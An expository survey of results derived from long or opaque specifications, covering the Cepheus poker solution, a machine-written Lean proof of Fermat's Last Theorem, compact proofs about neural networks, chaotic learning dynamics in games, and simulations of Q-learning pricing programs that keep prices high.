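*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives the mathematics that guarantees this. If a decision has *A* possible actions whose values differ by at most *L*, the total regret after *T* rounds is at most *L*√(*AT*), so the average regret per round is at most *L*√(*A*/*T*), which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. If each player's average regret over the whole game is at most a small amount ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the averaged policies. This analysis lets us know before the program starts that the averaged policies will approach an equilibrium, but not how the equilibrium policy will play a pair of nines.

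### Solving the full game

Cepheus used a faster variant called CFR+. Its main change is to reset negative totals to zero after every round, so that the algorithm can use an action with a bad record again as soon as it becomes useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processors and completed 1,579 rounds.

| | Kuhn poker | Heads-up limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 12 | 3.19 × 10¹⁴, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging equivalent ones |
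| Size of the solution | A few lines | 10.9 terabytes, compressed |
| Work needed | A page of algebra | 900 years of one processor's time |
| Average gain for a perfect opponent | None | 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand |

The big blind is the unit of stakes. The last row gives the policy's exploitability, which is how far it falls short of an equilibrium against the opponent best able to beat it. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because this shortfall is so small. Someone could play the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, and still have about a one in 20 chance of finishing behind through bad luck.

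The final policy comes from the last rounds of play because the average over all rounds turned out to be more exploitable. The convergence theorem covers only averages, so the researchers had to calculate the exploitability of the final policy.

### Checking, looking up, summarising and understanding

Reading the policy at one decision point per second would take more than 400,000 years. But visitors to the project's website could easily look up a single decision, so the length of the full solution hardly matters to a player who wants to know what to do with a particular hand.

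The length of Cepheus's strategy also did not prevent checking, since the calculation of exploitability covers every possible opponent. Matches would have been a poor substitute. Two earlier programs, Polaris 2008 and Hyperborean 2009, lost to Cepheus by similar amounts, 22.2 and 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent could win 235 thousandths per hand from Polaris and 441 from Hyperborean.

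Summarising the policy is harder, though Bowling and colleagues found a few regularities. The dealer should almost never open by calling, which agrees with conventional wisdom, and Cepheus does so 0.06% of the time. As dealer, it also almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, although some strong players do so with many hands. These rules cover only a few decisions, and nobody knows a short statement that covers the rest. Tammelin and colleagues shrank the files by using the values for one hand to predict those for similar hands and storing only the errors. The policy therefore has a good deal of regularity, but the compressed version still fills terabytes.

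The rules of poker, the code for CFR+ and the number of rounds together determine the whole policy and would fit in a small book, so in one sense the policy has a short exact description. But this description is the specification, and deriving a decision from it takes 900 processor-years, unless someone finds a quicker way.

To understand a solution, we need to know the reasons for it. In Kuhn's game we can explain why the second player bluffs with a jack one time in three, since any other frequency would give the first player a profitable response. The same principle applies to hold'em, but the right frequency at one decision depends on the frequencies at a vast number of others. We can therefore understand the principle and the method of calculation but still be unable to follow the reasons for a particular decision.

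### A proof of 13 million lines

In September 2026 a computer checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem far longer than any person could read. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a large body of earlier mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

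People most need to read that line, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that the statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a separate project to formalise the theorem, repeated the check. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof passed, although compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling the library on a machine with 96 processor cores. He adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, because it follows published arguments that experts already accepted. They understood the proof from those arguments before a computer checked the 13 million lines.

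Machine checking can also go wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. The company had found a text operation for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. That contradiction makes it possible to prove anything. The trick works only if the proof relies on the compiler, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions shows this reliance as an extra axiom. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the trick does not affect it. The Lean developers fixed the bug within days.

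*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to produce another version of the proof that was one seventh as long as the first. The agents started with 47 results from the first version and a list of milestones, which may account for some of the reduction in length. The shorter proof is still nearly two million lines long, which is too long to read.

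### Compact proofs about neural networks

If a trained neural network has a finite set of possible inputs, one can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding the network's mechanism allows a shorter proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each started from a different random state. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

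The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks give much more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most attention. They used this to devise 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. One shortcut relies on a theorem that if a network with this simple architecture is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four.

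| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider the numbers only in pairs | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. A short proof leaves out small parts of the weights that the explanation does not cover, so it must allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some networks may be reliable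 even though no short proof can show why.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as rearrangements of four or five objects. A more complete explanation of how these networks work gave shorter proofs and stronger guarantees than earlier explanations had. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade such explanations.

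Researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a second network that redescribes the first one's activity across many layers as a combination of simpler features. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. Its main experiments use a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method gives meaningful limits on the error within some single layers, but across a whole model the errors add up until the proof no longer guarantees anything.

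### Short approximate descriptions

One reply is that people seldom need the exact answer, and a long solution may have a short description that is nearly right. Poker partly supports this. Before Cepheus, researchers solved simplified versions of hold'em that treated similar situations as identical. The largest had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ decision points, several hundred times fewer than the full game. One such program, Hyperborean 2011, lost to Cepheus by only 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while professionals hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

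But a perfect opponent could win 106 from the same program. The approximation held up against Cepheus only because Cepheus is not designed to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. A later program used the same simplified game with a policy chosen to limit worst-case losses. A perfect opponent could win only 37 from it, and its results against Cepheus were not clearly different. So the quality of an approximation depends partly on whether its designers cared about the average or the worst case.

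For neural networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple layered networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Their method instead carries a summary of the activity from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The summary contains averages, measures of how values vary together and, for greater precision, further corrections.

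For networks of a fixed depth and sufficient width *n*, the method can reach a given small error with roughly *n* times less computation than sampling. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient. Its advantage grew for rare events, which sampling estimates poorly because a one-in-a-million event turns up about once in a million runs. Wu and colleagues hope that such estimates could eventually help developers train models with a much lower risk of rare catastrophic failures. But their guarantee concerns the average error over networks with random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could still be far off. The theory also does not cover the structure that training gives weights.

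## Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

The convergence theorem behind the poker program Cepheus covers only the average of its successive policies, and the policies themselves may never settle. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002), two simple learners play rock-paper-scissors, and in simulations their strategies can change chaotically forever. The specification is only a few lines long, and it is complete because each learner's environment is the other learner.

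### The payoffs and the learning rule

A win earns 1 and a loss −1. A tie earns the first player ε, a number between −1 and 1, so the first player's payoffs are:

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ε | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | ε | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | ε |

The second player has the same table with −ε for ties, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters who must each fill the same time slot with sports, news or drama. If both choose the same category, the one with the better programmes gets more of the audience. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move one third of the time.

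Sato and Crutchfield (2002) set out the learning rule in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. Each player keeps a score for every move and plays many rounds between updates so that luck averages out. At each update, the player adds each move's average payoff to that move's score. The player then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the score, where β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. An update therefore multiplies each old probability by *e* to the power of β times the move's average payoff, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

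Suppose ε is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49, and the second with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Against this opponent, rock earns the first player 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.25 on average. Paper earns 0.375 and scissors −0.125. After one update the first player's probabilities are 0.509, 0.0103 and 0.481. Paper earns the most, but its probability hardly grows because the player rarely chooses it. The second player updates at the same time, and its probability of rock rises to 0.515, so the first player's three payoffs are slightly different at the next update.

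If the updates are small and frequent, the rule becomes the replicator equation, which biologists also use to describe competing species:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *m*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*, *p*ᵢ is that move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix, and *m* is the player's average payoff over all three moves. One unit of time corresponds to ten updates like the one above.

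### A quantity that stays constant

A short calculation shows that these players never reach the equilibrium unless they start there. By the replicator equation, the logarithm of *x*ᵢ changes at the rate *p*ᵢ − *m*. Every column of the payoff table adds up to ε, so the three payoffs *p*ᵢ do too. The sum of the first player's three logarithms therefore changes at the rate ε − 3*m*. The second player earns −*m* on average, so the sum of that player's logarithms changes at the rate −ε + 3*m*. The two rates cancel, so the product of all six probabilities never changes.

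At the equilibrium this product is 1/729, its largest possible value. In the example it stays at about 1/13,000, so the players cannot approach the equilibrium. The constant product also prevents any probability in the example from falling below 108/13,000, or about 0.8%, because a player's other two probabilities multiply to at most 1/4 and the opponent's three to at most 1/27.

### Regular and chaotic paths

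Each player's probabilities add up to 1, so four numbers describe the state of both players. The constant product confines each path to a three-dimensional part of this four-dimensional space. When ties earn nothing, the simulations indicate that each path also stays on a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut and winds round it regularly. When ε is not zero, some of these surfaces break up, and a path that starts where one used to be can wander through a three-dimensional region. This makes chaos possible, because a path can't cross itself, and that restricts it much less in three dimensions than on a surface.

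Other surfaces survive, and regular paths lie arbitrarily close to chaotic ones. Sato and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell in advance whether an arbitrary starting point will lead to a regular or a chaotic path. They did not prove this, and for the starting points they tried, they could tell by running a simulation.

They calculated Lyapunov exponents to tell the two kinds apart. A Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which two neighbouring paths separate. If the largest exponent is λ, a tiny gap grows by a factor of roughly *e* to the power of λ*t* over a long time *t*. A positive value indicates chaos, while on a regular path the value is zero and gaps grow much more slowly. The table gives the largest exponent, in thousandths per unit of time, for five starting points. In all five, the first player starts with a probability of 0.5 for rock, and the second starts as in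 the example.

| First player's starting probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 28.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The exact values in the ε = 0 column are zero, so values of about 1 are within the error of the calculation. When ε is 0.5, moving one percentage point from scissors to paper (from 0.04 to 0.05) changes the path from chaotic to regular.

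The top right entry is the rate for the example above. At that rate, a small error doubles about every 11 units of time, roughly the period of a small oscillation around the equilibrium. An error of one millionth in a starting probability would therefore spoil a forecast of the path after about 220 units, and measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 110. The problem remains even if the start is known exactly, because computing the path introduces rounding errors, which simulations of Langton's ant do not have. On a computer that stores 16 digits, these errors grow to full size in about 600 units.

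### Learners that forget

So far the players have remembered every payoff equally. Sato and Crutchfield also let old payoffs fade by removing a fraction α of each score at every update. The product of the probabilities is then no longer constant, and paths from different starting points can converge on the same long-run behaviour, called an attractor. If the game is nearly zero-sum, the attractor can be the equilibrium, so a little forgetting can make the players' strategies converge to it.

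In other games, the long-run behaviour can be a cycle or a chaotic attractor. With α at 0.01 and a tie payoff of 0.5 for the first player, play settles into a cycle if the second player's tie payoff is 0.025 and becomes chaotic if it is −0.365. According to *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, chaos occurs only when the two tie payoffs add up to more than zero. As forgetting decreases, the cycle typically doubles in length repeatedly until play becomes chaotic.

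An observer can predict what players in a cycle will eventually do without knowing where they started, so a cycle is easier to predict than the paths of players who never forget. On a chaotic attractor, an observer can know which region the players will stay in, but not where in that region they will be far in the future.

### How common is chaos?

To test whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. Each player could choose from 50 moves, so 98 numbers described the state of both players. Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and varied the relation between the two players' payoffs from zero-sum to unrelated. The players used the rule above with β fixed at 0.01 and different amounts of forgetting. For each combination of payoff relation and forgetting,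 they averaged the results over at least ten games.

Players usually settled down if they forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum, but usually ended up in cycles or chaos if they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. In the most complicated cases, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later return to a high value. The most complicated behaviour occurred in games that were partly competitive, and Galla and Farmer did not know why.

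They could, however, calculate in advance roughly where the boundary lies between settling and not settling. They derived it for games with infinitely many moves, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. In such games the boundary depends only on the ratio of α to β and on how competitive the game is, and it is a good approximation for games with 50 moves. This predicts the type of behaviour but not the path, much as engineers can calculate whether a flow of water will be turbulent without knowing where each eddy will form.

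Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the calculation to more players. The range of conditions in which learners reliably reach a single stable point shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Simulations alone could not have established this, because a game with ten players and ten moves each already has 100 billion payoffs.

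These results concern one family of learning rules and games with random payoffs, which lack the structure of real games. Whether players converge also depends on the learning rule. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players and few moves each. It proves that a simple rule leads players to a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Having many players therefore does not rule out convergence, although this result does not apply to games like rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is mixed.

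### Games built to imitate other systems

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, with suitably chosen payoffs, the replicator equation can approximate, as closely as one likes, almost any smooth system that changes over time. This is a strong reason to doubt that a general theory could describe what these learners do in every game.

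Their construction first approximates the target system with equations for competing species. It then adds variables that stand for products of the original ones, which makes the equations simple enough to rewrite as learning in a two-player game. Equations with more terms require a game with more moves. As a demonstration, they built a game in which the players' probabilities trace out the Lorenz attractor, a famous example of chaos from a simplified weather model.

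A complete theory of learning in games would therefore have to be a theory of nearly all smooth systems. Andrade and colleagues later showed that the replicator equation can also carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether the players get close to an equilibrium. But both proofs use games designed for the purpose, and neither shows that learning in games found in practice will be so complicated.

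### Can any learning rule reach equilibrium in every game?

Switching to another learning rule may not fix this. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell showed that a large class of rules, in which each player knows only their own payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped that restriction in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) and proved that for some games, every rule that meets certain conditions fails to converge to the equilibria from some starting points.

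The example has two players with three moves each, and its equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of all strategies has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point within it. Suppose a learning rule leaves every equilibrium in place and eventually carries everything else into a thin tube around the loop. If we apply the rule for long enough to every stage of the shrinking, the original loop stays where it is and all the later stages land inside the tube. The loop would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube. This is impossible, just as a rubber band running round the inside of a bicycle tyre cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tyre.

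The theorem applies only to rules that are continuous, involve no chance and keep players at any equilibrium where they start. It also counts a rule as converging only if some quantity decreases until the players reach equilibrium and has the same value all round the loop. The theorem does not cover a rule that picks one equilibrium and heads straight for it. Nor does it cover a rule that jumps to random strategies, which eventually gets close to an equilibrium but may take extremely long. The loop also depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost no games have. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version by the same group, partly addresses this limitation. It shows that rules still fail to converge in nearby games without such coincidences, if the target is the set of approximate equilibria and players who start at any of these stay there.

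Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that for most games the real obstacle is computation. Players must find an equilibrium before they can head straight for it, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can find one in general. They conjecture that if a learning rule always converges and each of its steps is quick to compute, then a fast method for finding equilibria exists. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove this for two families of rules. The general conjecture remains open, and is harder to prove because a rule with quick steps might need an enormous number of them.

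The topological obstacle also occurs in games closer to machine learning, where players adjust continuous quantities. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) describes a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff formula contains no powers higher than squares. The points at which neither player can gain by a small adjustment form a six-edged loop and one separate point, so the argument about the tyre applies again. Common methods such as gradient descent with momentum cannot make this whole set a stable destination from every starting point. Methods that use randomness or aim for one selected point may still succeed.

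### Why the averages still approach equilibrium

In the zero-sum game, the time averages can be derived even when the path is chaotic. For any two moves *i* and *j*, the replicator equation gives

d/d*t* ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ.

Averaging both sides from time 0 to time *T* turns the left side into the total change in ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) divided by *T*. That change is bounded because no probability falls below a fixed positive level, so the left side approaches zero as *T* grows. The right side becomes the difference between what the two moves earn against the opponent's average mix. In the long run, all three moves must therefore earn the same against that mix, and the only mix with this property is one third each. The same argument with the roles reversed applies to the other player.

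The proof also shows how quickly this happens. In the example, where no probability falls below 0.8%, the average payoffs of any two moves differ by less than 0.01 after 1,000 units of time, long after the path has become impossible to forecast. The first player's average payoff approaches its equilibrium value, ε/3, although the payoff varies more along the way than it would at equilibrium.

In other games, a correct average can hide poor outcomes. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) study a large population whose members repeatedly choose between two options, such as two roads that become slower as more people use them. They prove that if people adapt fast enough and the two roads differ in travel time, the population's behaviour becomes chaotic, yet the average share on each road still approaches its equilibrium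 value.

The reason is similar when everyone learns in the same way. If *x* is the share on the first road and *b* its equilibrium value, each round adds a fixed multiple of *x* − *b* to the logarithm of (1 − *x*)/*x*. That logarithm stays bounded, so the deviations of *x* from *b* average out to zero over time. But the average cost does not return to its equilibrium value. With costs scaled as in the paper, the cost per person in any round is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*x* − *b*)², and the squared terms cannot cancel because they are never negative. The excess cost therefore depends on the size of the swings, which cannot be worked out from the average share.

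*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that chaos also arises in such games under other standard learning algorithms. The usual convergence proofs assume that learners take smaller steps as the possible congestion grows, which makes learners in large populations respond very slowly to delays.

### Equations for the expected error

Vidal and Durfee, in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, try to predict how often a learning agent will choose the wrong action, rather than what it will do. The agent has a best action in each situation, which can change when other agents change their behaviour. Its error is the probability that its current choice is not the best one. This error falls as the agent learns and rises when the other agents change.

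Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions. At each step it corrects a wrong choice with probability 0.3 and otherwise switches to another wrong one, and it never abandons a right choice. The best action changes with probability 0.2. Vidal and Durfee's equation then gives the new error as 0.2 + 0.545 × the old error. If the error starts at 0.95, it falls to 0.72 after one step and settles at 0.44. The error after *t* steps is 0.44 + 0.51 × 0.545ᵗ, a closed-form solution much like the one for the headline program.

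Vidal and Durfee tested the approach on a simulated market with two learning sellers, and the predicted errors followed roughly the same course as the observed ones. The observed errors took longer to start falling because the sellers began by trying prices at random. The predictions also came only partly from the specification. Vidal and Durfee used the market's rules to calculate how strongly the sellers affected each other, but they chose the learning rates by experiment because they had no formula for deriving them from the sellers' code.

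The simplified equation also assumes that whether one agent is right doesn't depend on whether another is. This may be reasonable in a large market, but it fails in rock-paper-scissors. If each player has settled on a single move, the right move is the one that beats the opponent's, so the two players can never both be right.

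## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program can record its rival's last price and respond to it, whereas the rock-paper-scissors players kept only one score for each move and could not react to what the opponent had just done. Pricing is also not zero-sum, because two sellers can both earn more if neither undercuts the other. In simulations, pairs of simple learning programs often end up charging well above the competitive level, although they exchange no messages and are not programmed to cooperate. This worries regulators because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and these programs can keep prices high without one.

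### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a state *s*, which is the situation it is in, and an action *a*. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Later profits count for less: each period of delay multiplies them by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. After each action the program changes a single entry:

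new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the state that follows, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose two sellers with costs of 1 per unit both charged 1.78 last period. One now cuts its price to 1.62 and earns 0.35 instead of the 0.32 it would have earned at 1.78. The table's entry for this cut was 6.20, and the highest entry for the new state is 5.90. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 5.90), or about 6.16. The entry falls even though the cut raised this period's profit, because the cut leads to a less valuable state. If the rival usually responds to price cuts with cuts of its own, the entries for states that follow a cut will be low, and the program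 can learn not to cut its price.

The program usually chooses the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks one at random. Otherwise it might never learn what the other actions earn.

### Why the convergence proof fails with a learning rival

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner's table converges to the correct values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, so an action taken in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each profit and next state. Exactly one table is then consistent with the update formula. The observed profits are correct on average, so the only systematic error in the bracket comes from the estimated value of the next state. The formula multiplies that estimate by δ, which is below 1, so repeated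 updates shrink the errors towards zero.

The assumption fails when the rival is also learning, because the rival's response to a price cut depends on its own table, which is not part of the state and keeps changing. The rival may match a cut now and ignore the same cut 10,000 periods later. The correct values therefore change while the program is estimating them, partly because of the program's own prices. Nothing guarantees in advance that two such programs will settle into stable behaviour, or that each will have learned a best response to the other if they do.

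### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that they ran experiments because this complexity made analytical results seem "currently out of reach". They simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products, who set prices simultaneously in every period. Each seller's program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price of each seller, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

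Their demand formula gives the following profits per period:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If the sellers met only once, each would undercut the other until both charged 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium. In repeated play, the threat of a price war can keep prices up. Suppose that any cut leads both sellers to charge 1.47 for ever. A seller that cuts its price then gains about 0.07 in profit once and loses about 0.11 in every later period, so cutting is unprofitable if δ is above roughly 0.4. But charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium, for any δ. Equilibrium theory therefore allows both high and low prices, and does not determine which of them two learning programs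 will reach.

The programs began by choosing prices at random, then experimented less and less. Calvano and colleagues treated a pair as settled when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly experimentation declined, with 1,000 runs of each. The pair settled in nearly all the runs, after between about 400,000 and several million periods. The average for the combination in the middle of the range was 850,000.

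The researchers measured the profit gain on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits. It averaged between 70% and 90% across all the combinations, and 85% for the one they studied most closely. For that combination, the gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. They waited until a pair had settled, forced one program to make the most profitable price cut for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies. The other program lowered its price in the next period. Both prices then rose again, usually reaching their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it. If both had been charging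 1.78, the other program's next price was about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut.

The programs also priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to price cuts. The profit gain dropped to 16% when δ was 0.35, a value at which future losses hardly matter. Both results suggest that the response to price cuts kept prices high.

The researchers could not describe a typical policy, even though they could read every entry in the final tables and so knew what each program would do in all 225 states. The response to a price cut varied irregularly from run to run, and the average of all the policies was almost flat, unlike any of them. Both programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of runs, on two different constant prices in 37%, on a cycle of two periods in 24% and on a longer cycle in 12%. In about half the runs, both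 programs were playing exact best responses to each other at the prices they settled on.

### What theorists have proved since

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025; revised November 2026) reviews several partial results. In one, Banchio and Mantegazza studied programs that have no memory and rarely experiment. Such a program corrects the entry for a price only when it chooses that price, so the entries for neglected prices can stay wrong for a long time. If both programs have similar errors, they tend to change prices together, and each learns that high prices are profitable because the other is charging them too. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it makes the programs return to high prices repeatedly.

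Clemens Possnig analysed learning algorithms that choose firms' quantities rather than prices and store a policy separately from their estimates of value. When the learning steps are small, a differential equation describes how the policies change on average, and its stable points are the possible long-run outcomes. Possnig showed that the policies reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if the algorithms observe more than the last period's price.

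A broader result builds on the folk theorem of game theory, according to which repeated play between patient enough players can support almost any division of profits that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) proves a version for learning programs. For any such division, there are policies with limited memory that come as close as one likes to the target profits, and any departure from them strictly lowers the profit of the player who departs. If the programs' Q-tables start close enough to the tables for these policies and the learning rates are small enough, the programs will very probably follow the policies for ever. The proof also assumes that δ is close to 1, that the memory is long enough and, in its main form, that each player sees the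 others' past actions.

The same paper proves a similar result for a family of gradient methods that includes a version of the replicator rule from rock-paper-scissors. That result is compatible with the chaos in rock-paper-scissors, because all three moves earn the same payoff at the game's only equilibrium, so a player loses nothing by deviating from it.

The theorem shows that learning can stay at a collusive outcome once it is nearby. But it applies equally to outcomes with much lower prices, and it doesn't give the probability of reaching either kind from an ordinary starting point. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", which goes well beyond what they prove. They leave to future work the size of the regions from which learning reaches each outcome.

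Chica and colleagues do give a probability. Their model allows any number of firms and any finite list of prices. The programs remember last period's prices, experiment for a limited time and from then on always choose the price with the highest entry. All firms will charge a particular high price *p* for ever if two conditions hold when experimentation ends:

- *p* has the highest entry in every firm's table, both in the current state and in the state where all firms have just charged *p*.
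- In the latter state, no other price has an entry above π/(1 − δ), which is the value of earning the profit from *p* for ever.

For a price of 1.78, this limit is about 0.32/0.05 = 6.4. As the firms repeat the price, its entry moves towards 6.4 and the other entries do not change, so no other price can overtake it. The other entries may be badly wrong, but the programs never correct them because they never choose those prices again.

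Chica and colleagues show that this can happen by following one path, in which every entry starts at zero and all the firms happen to choose *p* in every period of experimentation. The entry for *p* grows while the others stay at zero, so the firms never learn that undercutting would be profitable. The outcome is therefore at least as likely as this path. With two firms and 15 prices, the path's probability is at most 1 in 50,625, because both firms must pick *p* by chance in each of the first two periods. The same argument works for the competitive price.

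Another of their results assumes that the entries start at random values and that the learning rates during experimentation add up to less than one quarter. At the rate of 0.15 in the example above, two periods of experimentation add up to 0.30, which already exceeds that limit.

These proofs do not explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. In the runs they studied most closely, random experimentation alone visited each entry about 20 times, so the programs had tried undercutting. Chica and colleagues point out that after long experimentation their two conditions can also hold because the programs have learned how the rival responds to cuts. But nobody has yet derived from the specification either how often that happens or the 85% profit gain.

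### A faster learner

Calvano and colleagues expected more advanced programs to learn faster, because Q-learning updates one table entry at a time and ignores the similarity between neighbouring prices. Frick (2026) tested this in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, using a method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices from a continuous range, so a single observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. In the same simulated market, some pairs of these programs took only about 50,000 periods to learn to keep prices high and respond to price cuts.

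The results were less reliable than with Q-learning. The average profit gain was about 30%, below the 40% benchmark Frick gives for uniformly random prices. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, each of which covered one firm in one run. (The paper's abstract gives the same figure as a share of simulations.) Profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

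The 36% is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because the figure was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. The responses to the forced cuts are more informative. In the cases that passed the test, the rival cut its price for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices step by step, each matching the other.

### The critics' case

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the inner workings of Q-learning and concluded that there was "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version that *Management Science* published in June 2026, they argue that Q-learning takes so long to reach a collusive equilibrium that the timescale is "irrelevant to the firm's objective".

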